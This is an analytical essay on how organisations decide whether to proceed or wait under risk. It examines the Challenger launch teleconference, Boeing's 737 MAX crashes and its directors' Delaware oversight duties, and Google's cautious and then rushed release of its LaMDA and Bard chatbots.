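Unlike the Pfizer executives who stopped torcetrapib, the managers who argued about launching the space shuttle Challenger on the night of 27 January 1986 had no limit set in advance and no count of deaths that had crossed it. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, thought the next morning would be too cold for the rockets. Thiokol's managers agreed at first, then changed their minds. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven people on board, including Christa McAuliffe, a schoolteacher. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, chaired by William Rogers, questioned nearly everyone involved, so the record of this decision is unusually full.

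### O-rings and cold

Each booster was a stack of steel segments, and two thin rubber O-rings sealed each joint between them against hot gas. At ignition the pressure bent the joint and widened the gap, so the rubber had to spring back within a fraction of a second. Cold rubber is stiff, and Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, compared sealing the joint with it to pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. In tests in 1985, an O-ring stayed in contact with the moving metal at 100°F and lost contact for 2.4 seconds at 75°F. At 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers ended the test.

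The coldest previous launch was in January 1985, when the O-rings were at 53°F. Gas blew past two of them and left the grease jet black. The forecast for Challenger's launch was about 26°F. But gas had also escaped on a flight at 75°F, and the managers on the call compared only the flights with damage, which showed no clear link between temperature and damage. The commission later included the flights without damage to these joints in the comparison.

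| O-ring temperature at launch | Flights with damage | Flights without damage |
|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 0 |
| 66°F or above | 3 | 17 |

If temperature had made no difference, the chance that all four cold flights would be among the seven damaged ones would have been about 1 in 300. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because another change could also have caused damage. From February 1984, NASA checked the joints for leaks at a higher air pressure, which blew holes in the putty protecting the O-rings, and all four cold flights came after that. Among the 15 flights from then on, all four cold ones and two of the 11 warm ones had damage. The probability of all four cold flights being damaged by chance was then about 1 in 90. The evidence was still strong, but nobody presented the full comparison that night.

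### The teleconference

At 8:45 p.m. Thiokol's engineers and managers in Utah joined a call with NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which supervised the boosters, and the launch site in Florida. Bob Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, recommended that NASA not launch with the O-rings below 53°F. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project at Marshall, asked Joe Kilminster, Thiokol's vice president for the booster programme, for his view. Kilminster said he could not recommend a launch either.

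George Hardy, a senior Marshall engineer, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against it. Mulloy asked, "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?" He later testified that he might have used some of those words. He said he objected because Thiokol was inventing a new temperature limit on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights without one. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, could see why NASA disputed the 53°F figure, but not how the agency could accept a launch below 40°F, the lowest temperature for which he understood the motor to be qualified.

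Thiokol asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, went through the evidence again with a sketch and photographs until they realised nobody was listening. Tests where O-rings had sealed even with large pieces cut out of them reassured the managers, but Thiokol had run those tests at ordinary temperatures. Mulloy also cited two tests at 30°F, which used a full-size O-ring but not a real joint. Jerry Mason, the senior Thiokol executive present, said they had to make a management decision, and told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The four managers then agreed to recommend the launch.

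Back on the call, Kilminster read out their reasons. A Marshall manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Brian Russell, a Thiokol engineer in the room, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that his silence was his biggest regret (*40 years later, a new look at lessons from the Challenger disaster*, 2026). McDonald, by his own account, refused to sign the approval, so Kilminster signed it and faxed it from Utah. The launch director and three other top officials never learned that Thiokol had objected. Nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the call, which surprised the commission.

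### Who had to prove what

NASA normally expected a contractor to show that its equipment was ready to fly. Lund testified that this time "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and that he did not notice the reversal until days later. Russell calls this demand impossible in Michigan Public's *40 years after Challenger* (2026). The engineers could show that cold increased the risk but not that the joint would fail, and some joints had survived conditions that damaged others.

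An invented example shows how the burden of proof can decide whether a launch goes ahead. Suppose that a launch is acceptable if the chance of disaster is below 5%, and that the engineers can say only that it is between 2% and 40%. If they must prove the launch safe, they have to show that the whole range is below 5%. They can't, so the launch is called off. If they must prove it unsafe, they have to show that the whole range is above 5%. They can't do that either, so the launch goes ahead. The evidence and the acceptable risk are the same in both cases, but uncertainty counts against whichever conclusion has to be proved.

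The countdown would continue unless somebody intervened, so stopping it counted as an action. Anyone who proposed stopping needed a case that could withstand hostile questions, while those who wanted to launch only had to find that case inconclusive. The engineers would not have had to argue for stopping if the launch rules had set a minimum joint temperature. Gene Thomas, the launch director, testified that he would not have launched if the official criteria had included the 53°F limit.

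The next morning, NASA received a similar warning about ice on the launch pad. Rockwell, which built the shuttle, said that it could not assure a safe flight because it did not know where the ice would go. NASA's managers did not take this as a recommendation against launching. The commission agreed that Rockwell had been ambiguous, but thought that NASA again seemed to want proof of danger. The ice did not cause the accident, so Rockwell's warning would probably have been forgotten if Challenger had survived. An AI company's safety team would face the same difficulty if managers asked it to prove that a new model would do harm, because tests before release can raise doubts more easily than they can settle them.

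### What a delay would have cost

A short postponement would have done little harm. That afternoon Thiokol had suggested waiting only until noon or later. But NASA had already delayed the flight five times, and the press was mocking the delays. On 27 January technicians had struggled to remove a screw from a door latch because they had no drill at first, and the one they then got had no battery. By the time they had sawn the screw off, the wind was too strong to launch. On CBS, Dan Rather called the episode "high-tech low comedy".

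A 53°F limit would also have applied to later launches, which explains Mulloy's remark about April. NASA had promised a shuttle that could fly routinely year-round. It had managed nine flights in 1985, had scheduled 15 for 1986 and was aiming for 24 a year by 1990. The House Committee on Science and Technology's *Investigation of the Challenger Accident* (1986) concluded that the drive for 24 flights "directly contributed to unsafe launch operations", and accepted that Congress had helped create the pressure. The commission found no evidence of outside pressure on the launch decision, despite rumours that the White House had wanted McAuliffe in space for President Reagan's State of the Union address, scheduled for the evening of the launch.

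Thiokol's booster contract, worth about $800 million, was up for renewal that year, and Russell recalls that NASA seemed likely to invite other companies to compete for the work. The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed themselves "to accommodate a major customer". Mason testified that NASA's remarks had made little difference to him, and Kilminster still says that NASA's insistence did not decide the matter.

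In July 1985 Boisjoly had also used the fear of losing the contract to argue for safety, warning that NASA might turn to a competitor if Thiokol didn't fix the joint soon. A fatal accident would endanger the contract more than a postponement would. But NASA's displeasure was immediate and certain, while the managers thought an accident very unlikely.

### Who paid for the decision

McDonald had told NASA that he would not want to explain to a board of inquiry why they had launched. Within weeks, at a closed hearing of such a board, Mulloy said that everyone had concluded the temperature was no problem, and McDonald stood up at the back of the room to say that Thiokol had recommended against launching below 53°F. Thiokol then demoted him. Members of Congress vowed that the company would never get another NASA contract if it punished its engineers for speaking out, and Thiokol put McDonald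 in charge of redesigning the joint.

Although the disaster had proved him right about the launch, Thiokol punished him for embarrassing the company and relented only when the punishment put its contracts at risk. Boisjoly and Bob Ebeling, who had called the engineers together on the afternoon before the launch, spoke to reporters anonymously because they feared for their jobs. Boisjoly later left Thiokol and became a prominent speaker on engineering ethics. Ebeling felt guilty for 30 years about not having done more.

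Mulloy and William Lucas, Marshall's director, both retired from NASA in 1986. Lucas had heard at 5 a.m. on launch day that Thiokol's concern was resolved. Prosecutors charged nobody, and Thiokol kept the booster work. The decision was hard to trace to one person because Marshall's managers could say that they had launched on Thiokol's written recommendation, Thiokol's managers could say that NASA had rejected their first one, and the officials at the top could say that nobody had told them. Some of the managers lost their careers, but only after the accident, whereas McDonald's demotion shows that an engineer could be punished for making a disagreement public.

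### Routine or surrender

In 1996 the sociologist Diane Vaughan gave an influential explanation of the disaster that does not depend on anyone knowingly doing wrong. In what she called the *normalisation of deviance*, people notice a departure from what they expected, find a reason to tolerate it, and see nothing terrible happen. The departure then becomes part of what they expect, and they judge the next one against it.

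The history of the O-rings fits this closely. The designers had not expected hot gas to touch them. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, inspectors found that gas had burned 0.053 inches into one. Engineers calculated that the damage could get no deeper than 0.090 inches and showed in a laboratory that a ring would still seal with 0.095 inches missing, so they classed the damage as acceptable. In April 1985 a ring in a nozzle joint lost 0.171 inches and never sealed, and the backup ring was damaged too. Mulloy imposed a formal constraint on further launches, then waived it for every flight up to and including Challenger's last.

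Mulloy waived the constraint openly, using an established procedure. Thiokol's engineers had supplied many of the reasons for flying, and in August 1985 the company told NASA's headquarters that flying was safe as long as the joints passed certain checks. NASA had once asserted that the boosters could fly every week for 100 years without a failure. Each safe return seemed to confirm that flying was safe, but even with a 5% chance of disaster on each flight, there would be a 29% chance of 24 safe flights in a row.

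Others think that managers knew the risk was serious but gave in to schedule pressure. The best evidence is that Lund changed his mind about an hour after recommending against the launch, although no new test of a cold joint had appeared. Russell had also written a memo in December 1985 asking for the unsolved O-ring problem to be marked as closed. When Rogers asked why, Russell answered, "Because I was asked to do it." The House committee also found that NASA and Thiokol had recognised the problem early enough to fix it, and had put schedules and costs ahead of safety.

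Vaughan's account explains the years before the launch better than the last half hour. Thiokol's engineers had come to accept damaged O-rings, but not a launch at 26°F, and everyone in the room knew they opposed it. Yet nothing in the testimony suggests that any manager expected to lose the shuttle. Lund and Mason remembered a calm discussion of the facts. Most likely, years of tolerated damage had made the risk look small, and the managers let an important customer's wishes settle any remaining doubt.

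If Vaughan is right, the managers underestimated the chance of disaster, and the threat of harsher punishment would have had little effect, because people don't fear being blamed for an accident they don't expect. Replacing the managers would not have helped much either, since their successors would have inherited the same idea of acceptable damage. If the managers instead saw the danger and gave way, harsher personal consequences for harm, or milder ones for delay, might have changed their decision. The House committee spread the blame more widely. It disagreed with the commission's emphasis on poor communication, because managers at every level had received information about the joint and none had proposed grounding the shuttles.

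### What NASA changed

The shuttles did not fly again until 29 September 1988, according to Scientific American, so the decision to launch on time led to 32 months without flights as well as seven deaths. Engineers redesigned the joint and re-examined the rest of the vehicle. NASA changed its procedures so that a contractor's objections would reach the launch team. NASA's *Implementation of the Recommendations* records that the agency also began to rely less on the shuttle, because the commission had blamed that reliance for a "relentless pressure" to fly more often.

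On 1 February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing another seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had struck its wing during launch. Foam had hit shuttles on many earlier flights without causing a disaster, and managers had come to regard it as a maintenance problem. The investigators blamed NASA's organisation as well as the foam, and found barriers that had "stifled professional differences of opinion". Engineers had wanted photographs of the wing while Columbia was in orbit, but managers again expected them to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, which they could not do without the photographs. The procedures for objecting to a launch were no help once the shuttle was in space.

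## Boeing's 737 MAX and the legal duties of directors

Unlike the NASA and Thiokol managers, who decided on the Challenger launch in one evening, Boeing's directors had years to ask about the safety of the 737 MAX airliner, and more than four months between its two fatal crashes to ask for it to be grounded. The crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed all 346 people on board. Shareholders then sued the directors, and the judge's rulings describe in unusual detail what directors of an American company risk when they go ahead, wait or pay no attention.

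### New engines on an old design

Boeing's first worry was falling behind its rival Airbus. In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, an existing airliner with new engines that would burn about 15% less fuel. Boeing could put new engines on the 737, a design from the 1960s, or develop a new aircraft, which would take years longer. In February 2011 its chief executive, James McNerney, was still telling analysts to expect a new aircraft. Airbus then won more than 600 orders and commitments for the A320neo at the Paris air show in June. In July American Airlines, for years a loyal Boeing customer, ordered 260 Airbus jets and 200 737s, 100 of them a version with new engines that Boeing had not yet formally launched. Boeing's board approved that version, the 737 MAX, at the end of August.

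This choice was not reckless, since airlines knew the 737 well and Airbus did much the same thing without comparable accidents. But Boeing now had to catch up with Airbus, and it had promised airlines that pilots of the older 737 could fly the MAX without expensive simulator training. It agreed to give Southwest Airlines a $1 million discount per aircraft if that training proved necessary.

The new engines were larger and sat further forward, so the aircraft's nose tended to rise in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose back down by moving part of the tail. It relied on a single sensor at a time. In 2013 Boeing staff noted that calling MCAS a new function could lead to more certification work and training. Boeing later made MCAS much more powerful without telling the group at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that decided on training. In 2016 that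 group agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. When the Indonesian airline Lion Air considered simulator training in 2017, a Boeing pilot persuaded it not to go ahead.

Anyone at Boeing who proposed simulator training could calculate its cost to the company from the Southwest contract, but nobody could put a similar figure on the risk of leaving it out.

### Between the crashes

On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. A faulty sensor had triggered MCAS, which pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots tried to counter it. The evening before, a different crew had the same fault in the same aircraft, switched off the system that moved the tail and landed safely.

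Within ten days Boeing and the FAA reminded pilots of the procedure for such a fault, and Boeing began rewriting the software. The aircraft kept flying, which was the default. An FAA analysis that December estimated that, without a fix, MCAS could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, or one every two or three years.

The estimate made a weaker case for grounding the aircraft than it may seem to, because it was for an eventual fleet of about 4,800 and only about 300 were flying that winter. If the risk was the same for every aircraft, the estimate implies roughly a 1% chance of another crash before 10 March 2019. Officials who expected new software within months could have thought that acceptable. But the estimate was probably far too low. At that rate, the chance of at least one such crash in the MAX's first 17 months of service, when the fleet was smaller still,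 would have been under 2%, so Lion Air's crash was a reason to doubt the estimate.

Investors were not asking Boeing to stop. In December 2018 the board raised the dividend by 20% and authorised up to $20 billion in share buybacks. The share price reached a record high on 1 March 2019.

Nine days later an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after MCAS had again responded to a false reading, killing 157 people. China grounded the aircraft the next day and European regulators followed on 12 March. That day Dennis Muilenburg, who had succeeded McNerney in 2015, called President Trump to vouch for its safety. The United States grounded it on 13 March, after most other countries had. Regulators were herding, as career-concerns models predict, but within three days they had switched from allowing flights to stopping them, because a regulator that let the MAX fly now risked being wrong alone. American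 airlines could not use the aircraft again until late 2020, after Boeing had changed MCAS to compare two sensors and the FAA had required simulator training.

### Deciding and failing to decide

Boeing, like most large American companies, is incorporated in Delaware, whose courts decide what its directors owe to the company and its shareholders. (Passengers' families sue under other laws.) Shareholders can bring a *derivative suit* against directors on the company's behalf, and any money they win goes to the company. They must normally ask the board to sue first, unless they can show that too many directors can't consider the request impartially, for instance because they would probably be liable themselves.

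Directors' main protection is the *business judgment rule*, whose standard statement comes from *Aronson v. Lewis* (Moore, 1984). Courts presume that directors acted on an informed basis, in good faith and in the honest belief that they were serving the company, and anyone who challenges a decision has to rebut that presumption. Directors lose the protection if they have a personal interest in the decision or were grossly negligent in informing themselves.

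The business judgment rule also covers decisions to wait. As Moore put it, "a conscious decision to refrain from acting" can be a valid business judgment. The rule does not cover directors who gave up their role or who failed to act without deciding not to. A board that studies a risky product and votes to delay it for a year therefore has the same protection as one that studies it and votes to launch. According to the State of Delaware's corporate law website, the rule applies even when a decision later proves unwise.

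In the best-known case in which directors lost this protection, the Delaware Supreme Court in 1985 held the directors of Trans Union liable for approving a sale of the company too hastily and carelessly. The sale price was well above the market price, and critics quoted in *Directors Monetary Liability for Actions or Omissions Not in Good Faith* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2009) thought the ruling unfair and likely to discourage people from becoming directors. But the board had not obtained a valuation study, which its advisers could have produced in a couple of days, according to *Wrongful Omissions by Corporate Directors* (Miller, 2008). Delaware soon allowed companies to adopt charter clauses that spare directors from paying damages for carelessness, though not for bad faith.

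A different duty applies when directors never considered a problem at all. They must try in good faith to ensure that the company has a system for bringing them timely and accurate information, including about whether the company is obeying the law. The duty is named after the Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation* (1996), which concerned a healthcare company whose employees had broken the law. The Delaware Supreme Court adopted this standard in 2006. Directors breach it if they knowingly fail to set up any such system, or set one up and then consciously ignore it.

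Carelessness is not enough to breach this duty. Miller points out the odd result that a shareholder who challenges a badly made decision has to show gross negligence, while one who challenges a failure to consider something also has to show that directors knowingly disregarded their duty. Shareholders seldom prove this. Judges have called such a claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff, and Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) predicted that it would remain so despite an important ruling for shareholders that June.

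That ruling was the Delaware Supreme Court's *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). A listeria outbreak at Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, had killed three people and led the company to recall all its products. Its board had no food safety committee and no regular process for hearing about food safety, although this is arguably an ice cream company's most important risk. The court let the shareholders' suit go ahead.

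| | Directors considered the question and recorded their reasons | Directors never considered it |
|---|---|---|
| **The company goes ahead** | The business judgment rule protects them, unless they were grossly negligent or knowingly broke the law. | They may be liable if they consciously neglected to monitor a central safety or legal risk. |
| **The company holds back** | The rule protects them on the same terms. | The rule does not apply, but a suit over a missed business opportunity would be very hard to win. |

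### The first Boeing ruling

Two public pension funds, from New York and Colorado, led the derivative suit over the MAX. Judge Morgan Zurn of the Delaware Court of Chancery let their claim against the directors proceed in *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021), which relied heavily on *Marchand*. At that stage she had to accept the funds' allegations as true, many of them drawn from Boeing's board papers.

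In the years before the Lion Air crash, no board committee was directly responsible for aircraft safety, and the audit committee, which handled risk, concentrated on financial risks. The board did not discuss safety regularly or require managers to report on it. Managers mentioned it at their own discretion, usually while reporting on production or business plans. Employees had no channel for taking safety concerns to the directors. Boeing dealt with the FAA constantly, but Zurn did not accept that complying with a regulator's rules meant the board itself was monitoring safety.

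The second group concerned the months between the crashes, when the directors could no longer claim to have had no warning. They first discussed the Lion Air crash together on 23 November, nearly four weeks after it happened, on an optional call. The funds alleged that the directors accepted Muilenburg's assurances and treated the crash largely as a public relations problem. In February 2019 the board formally decided to delay its own investigation until regulators had finished theirs. Zurn concluded that the funds had adequately alleged both kinds of breach, namely that the board had set up no real system for monitoring safety and that it had then ignored the crash as a warning about MCAS.

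The February decision shows that meeting minutes do not automatically protect directors. The minutes recorded a choice to wait, but the board had put off finding out whether the aircraft was safe, and passengers kept flying on it in the meantime.

Zurn also considered statements that David Calhoun, a director who became chairman in October 2019, made to journalists that year. Calhoun said the board had met very quickly after the first crash and had considered grounding the aircraft. On the evidence before her, those statements were false, and they suggested that the directors knew what they should have done. In *Director Defendants’ Motion for Clarification Pursuant to Court of Chancery Rule 59(f)*, the directors objected that she had seen only a partial record, without the complete transcripts of Calhoun's interviews. Zurn dismissed the claims against Boeing's officers, who ran the company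 day to day.

No trial tested these facts, because the two sides settled for $237.5 million in November 2021. The directors did not admit wrongdoing (AP, *Boeing settles with funds that sued after 737 Max crashes*, 2021). Lieff Cabraser, one of the funds' law firms, calls it the largest cash settlement of a Caremark claim in Delaware. But insurers for the directors and executives paid it, and the money went to Boeing, less lawyers' fees (The Columbian, *Boeing board agrees to $237.5 million settlement of 737 MAX shareholder lawsuit*). The crashes had cost the company more than $20 billion (Bloomberg Law, *Boeing Directors Agree to $237.5 Million 737 Max Settlement*, 2021), so the insurers' payment covered little more than 1% of the loss.

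Boeing also agreed to keep a permanent board committee on aerospace safety, to separate the jobs of chief executive and chairman, and to have at least three directors with relevant expertise.

### A board with plenty of reports

On 5 January 2024, a panel filling an unused doorway blew off a 737 MAX at about 15,000 feet. Everyone survived. Workers at Boeing's factory had removed four bolts to make a repair and not put them back. Shareholders sued the directors again, and in August 2026 the same judge dismissed the case. The dismissal was full and permanent, according to Nelles, Traps and Engebretson-Schooley, whose firm defended the directors.

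The difference was that the board had documented its oversight of safety. Zurn (2026), in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, records that the board discussed safety at every meeting and that its safety committee met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024. The shareholders listed 95 pages of warnings the directors had received about defective parts, inexperienced workers, debris left in aircraft and false certification of completed work. Zurn was unwilling to treat thorough reporting as evidence of disloyalty. Many of the warnings described ordinary business risks, and others were unrelated to the missing bolts. Where problems persisted, managers had told the board how they were trying to solve them.

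The shareholders also argued that the board had approved production targets that Boeing could not meet safely. Zurn treated the targets as business decisions, which she presumed the directors had made in good faith. She also counted it in the directors' favour that Boeing had sometimes postponed production increases when problems arose.

Delaware law is close to pure process accountability because judges examine how directors reached a decision and hardly consider whether it was right. That should reduce outcome bias, but it can also protect a board from lawsuits while its company's problems continue. In 2023, Boeing managers told the directors that the problem of false or mistaken certification had not meaningfully improved, despite new training and other measures. The law required little more of the directors than a continuing effort.

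### Is fear of lawsuits a reason to ship?

Directors who cared only about liability would commission studies, hold long meetings and keep good minutes, and would then have almost no legal reason to prefer launching to waiting. If anything, the law slightly favours caution. Directors who never ask about safety can lose a case like *Marchand*, but they face very little legal risk for overlooking a profitable product. A judge whom Zurn quotes knew of no Delaware case that had held directors liable solely for failing to monitor business risk.

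Directors don't have to give way to impatient shareholders either. A 1989 ruling quoted in Open Casebook's *Fiduciary Duties of Directors* says they are not "obligated to follow the wishes of a majority of shares". They must act in the company's interests, but a board could easily argue that avoiding a disaster serves those interests.

Securities law gives executives a reason to be careful about what they announce, whether they launch or delay. If a company promises a launch date and then announces a delay, investors who lose money may sue over the promise. They could also sue over false reassurances about safety, and a federal suit over Boeing's safety statements was still pending in August 2026.

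Liability alone therefore can't explain a bias towards shipping, but its weakness may help explain why nothing offset the commercial pressure. In the threshold model, a director who expects insurers to pay stands to lose little personally from harm. Boeing's directors had even less to fear in 2018 than they would now, because *Marchand* was decided three months after the second crash. The pressure to go ahead came from customers and investors. American's order pushed Boeing into the MAX, Southwest's discount meant extra training would cost Boeing money, and investors drove the share price to a record while the aircraft kept flying. This evidence is circumstantial, since the public record doesn't show what each director was thinking, and directors who honestly believed the MAX was safe could have made the same choices.

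Stricter liability might not have changed those choices if the directors, like the managers in Vaughan's account of Challenger, did not expect a disaster. It might still have made them ask more questions before October 2018, which is the purpose of Caremark.

### The chief executives

Chief executives have more to lose than directors because their jobs are worth more to them. Boeing's board removed Muilenburg as chairman in October 2019 and dismissed him as chief executive that December, nine months after the second crash. By then he had repeatedly predicted that the MAX would soon fly again, and the head of the FAA had rebuked Boeing for its unrealistic schedule. It is hard to say how much the board was punishing him for the crashes and how much for failing to end the grounding.

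Muilenburg's total pay for 2018, the year of the first crash, was $23.4 million. He received no severance and gave up some share awards, but left with about $62 million in shares and pension benefits. In 2022 he paid $1 million to settle a federal regulator's charge that he had misled investors about the MAX's safety, without admitting or denying it. That year a jury acquitted the only person prosecuted over the MAX, a former chief technical pilot several levels below Muilenburg.

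Calhoun, who had sat on the board throughout, replaced Muilenburg as chief executive in January 2020. His contract offered him an additional $7 million for meeting goals that included returning the MAX to service safely and getting another new airliner, the 777X, into service. He never received that money because the 777X ran late. Delay could therefore cost him money whether or not it was justified.

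On 25 March 2024, eleven weeks after the panel blew out, Calhoun announced that he would step down by the end of the year. The chairman and the head of the airliner business were leaving too. Kelly Ortberg replaced Calhoun in August. Calhoun's reported pay for 2023 was $32.8 million, mostly in shares valued when he received them. He had turned down a bonus of about $2.8 million after the accident.

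An accident that killed nobody led a chief executive to announce his departure much sooner than two crashes that killed 346 people did. After the Lion Air crash, Boeing could blame the airline's maintenance and pilots, but the missing bolts were plainly Boeing's fault, and by then the company already had a reputation for unsafe aircraft. The accident also did immediate commercial damage. The FAA stopped Boeing from increasing production of the MAX, so airlines had to wait longer for their aircraft, and some of their chief executives asked to meet Boeing's directors without Calhoun.

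## Google's unreleased chatbot and the rush after ChatGPT

Google was ahead in chatbots when it demonstrated a conversational model called LaMDA in May 2021, but it kept LaMDA from the public because managers worried about what it might say. OpenAI, a much smaller company, released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and within weeks people inside and outside Google were asking why Google had waited. When Google announced its own chatbot in February 2023, employees complained that the company had rushed.

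### Why Google kept LaMDA back

LaMDA began as a side project of Daniel De Freitas, an engineer working on YouTube. His team wanted to release at least a limited early version around 2020. Managers refused because LaMDA did not meet Google's principles on safety and fairness, according to Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, a *Wall Street Journal* investigation from March 2023. Noam Shazeer, who had helped invent the transformer design behind modern language models, then joined the project. He and De Freitas tried to get LaMDA into Google's virtual assistant and later asked for a public demo, again without success.

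Google's May 2021 announcement of its chatbot LaMDA gives reasons for caution that concern the public. Language models often get facts wrong, and they can repeat biases, hateful speech and misleading information from the text they learn from. Executives also feared for Google's reputation and its search advertising, which brought in most of parent company Alphabet's revenue.

They had seen Microsoft withdraw a chatbot called Tay in 2016 after users provoked it into expressing support for Hitler. Google had also been through public disputes over its own research. Timnit Gebru, who studied AI ethics there, said Google fired her in late 2020 after she refused to retract a paper on the risks of models like LaMDA. Google denied this. In 2022 the company fired Blake Lemoine, an engineer who had published conversations with LaMDA and claimed it was sentient. Lemoine says Google had considered releasing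 a version that May and dropped the idea when his claims began to cause internal controversy. If he is right, Google dropped that release because of embarrassment rather than a new finding about safety.

At this stage Google resembled the regulator in the threshold model. Anyone could trace an offensive answer to Google, which had a huge business to protect, while waiting seemed to do it little harm. But it was already losing staff. De Freitas and Shazeer left in late 2021, frustrated that they couldn't release their chatbot to the public, and founded the company Character. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, had personally asked them to stay, without promising a release. They left a year before ChatGPT came out, so they can't have been reacting to OpenAI's success.

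### Code red

At a staff meeting in December 2022, employees asked whether Google had missed its chance. The Independent's *Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor to ChatGPT*, citing CNBC, reports that Pichai and Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI, said the company had to move "conservatively" because of its size and the "reputational risk" of answers that sound right but are badly wrong. Gizmodo's *Why Google Isn’t Rushing Forward With AI Chatbots* adds that they thought a start-up had less to lose, since a bad chatbot could reduce trust in Google's other products. Carpenter defends the FDA's caution on similar grounds, but Google would have been protecting its revenue as well as the public.

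Internally, managers were already preparing to move faster. Pichai had declared a "code red", as SiliconANGLE (2022) noted that month, and had invited Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, to review its AI plans. *The New York Times* saw a slide presentation of those plans and reported, in an article carried by Deccan Herald, that Google intended to unveil more than 20 products in 2023 and demonstrate a search engine with chatbot features. Google prioritized accuracy and safety for the search engine, but it set a lower standard for other products, where it would try to curb hateful, dangerous or false output rather than prevent it.

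Google now expected to lose more by waiting, and it had lowered the safety standard for some products. Language models had not become more truthful in those few weeks, and Google's executives were still saying in early 2023 that accuracy was a problem.

Several critics thought Google should have moved sooner. D. Sivakumar, a former research director, said it was "a moment of significant vulnerability for Google", although he had since helped found a company that sells search technology. Gaurav Nemade, a product manager on the chatbot until 2020, said Google was struggling to balance risk against staying ahead. Digital Trends wrote that its leaders' "overly cautious attitude" had made the company miss "a golden opportunity".

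Google also became more guarded about its research. *Google shared AI knowledge with the world until ChatGPT caught up* reports that in February 2023 Dean told his staff to hold off on sharing their work with outsiders because OpenAI had kept up with Google by reading its papers.

### Bard's first week

Google announced Bard, a chatbot based partly on LaMDA, on 6 February 2023, the day before Microsoft presented a version of Bing that used OpenAI's technology. In an advertisement, Bard wrongly suggested that the James Webb Space Telescope had taken the first pictures of a planet outside our solar system, according to South China Morning Post's *Google’s ChatGPT rival Bard gives wrong answer in ad, sending shares diving*. Reuters pointed out the mistake on 8 February, the day Google showed more of Bard at an event in Paris. Alphabet's shares fell by as much as 9%, and the company lost about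 $100 billion in market value.

Employees complained on Memegen, an internal forum. In one popular post, an employee told Pichai that the launch and the recent layoffs had been "rushed, botched, and myopic", according to Business Insider's *Google workers call Bard AI announcement 'rushed', 'botched'* (2023). Some of the anger was about the layoffs, since Google had announced about 12,000 job cuts less than three weeks before the launch. Bloomberg later reported that one employee had called Bard "worse than useless" and asked the company not to launch it. It also reported that Google had overruled an internal safety team's assessment that Bard was not ready for general use.

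### What investors punished

*Alphabet shares dive after Google AI chatbot Bard flubs answer in ad*, by Coulter and Bensinger, blamed the fall on both the error and an event that "failed to dazzle", which fed worries that Google was losing ground to Microsoft. One day's price change isn't enough to separate these causes, and Microsoft's presentation the day before may have contributed. Investors had known for two months that Google was behind, so the share price should already have reflected that, and the new information on 8 February was that Google's response looked weak.

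Reuters (2023) reported that Microsoft's shares rose by around 3% that day before giving up some of the gain. Investors who had concluded only that chatbots were unreliable would have had no reason to buy shares in a company that was adding one to its search engine. Microsoft's own preview also contained factual errors. Investors probably cared about Bard's mistake mainly as a sign that Google was losing the race.

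In July 2026, news broke that Google had postponed its flagship model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, by several months. The delay involved no public error, but Alphabet's shares still closed 4.4% lower, according to 中财网's *Gemini 3.5 Pro发布推迟数月 Alphabet股价大跌4.5%* (2026). That was a loss of roughly $200 billion, calculated from the August share price and market value in 界面新闻's *谷歌市值较高点蒸发逾7000亿美元，AI前景遭质疑* (2026). In dollars, this was twice the loss over Bard, because Alphabet had become much more valuable.

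Investors will evidently punish a delay even when no product has failed in public. But Google was late because the model had missed its targets, especially in coding, so the news was about quality as well as timing. Neither fall in the share price shows how investors would treat a company that held back an excellent model for safety reasons.

### The images of people

In February 2024 Google temporarily stopped Gemini, formerly Bard, from generating images of people, about three weeks after launching the feature. The image generator had made highly visible historical errors, including racially diverse pictures of Nazi-era German soldiers, and critics accused Google of "woke" bias. Google admitted that it had "missed the mark" (Goldman, 2025, *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*) and began restoring the ability that August.

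Google explained that it had tuned the generator to show a range of people but had failed to account for requests where that made no sense. It had cited unfair bias as one of the risks when it announced LaMDA, and its attempt to avoid that bias had now embarrassed it in a different way.

This pause was easy to justify because the pictures were public, Google was clearly responsible, and Gemini could still answer questions in text. When AI Overviews, the generated answers in Google's search results, told users to eat glue and rocks, the company made corrections but kept the feature, which was part of its main business. The image pause is therefore weak evidence that Google would stop a central product over a danger that only its own tests had revealed.

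### Fear of looking idle, or a mistake about demand

Before ChatGPT's success, holding back a chatbot or language model had looked fairly normal. OpenAI had at first withheld GPT-2 from the public, and Anthropic had an unreleased chatbot of its own in 2022. Afterwards, the same restraint looked like negligence. The inaction effect suggests one reason for this change, since ChatGPT's success was a setback for Google, much like the football coaches' earlier defeat.

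A simpler explanation is that Google had misjudged demand. Its managers doubted that people would accept a chatbot that made things up, and ChatGPT showed that a great many would. Suppose ChatGPT convinced managers that errors would do half as much harm as they had feared, and that waiting would do the public twice as much harm as they had thought. In the threshold model's invented example, the right threshold would then rise from 5/100, or 5%, to 10/50, or 20%, even if nobody worried about blame. Withholding LaMDA also protected people less once they could get false answers from ChatGPT instead.

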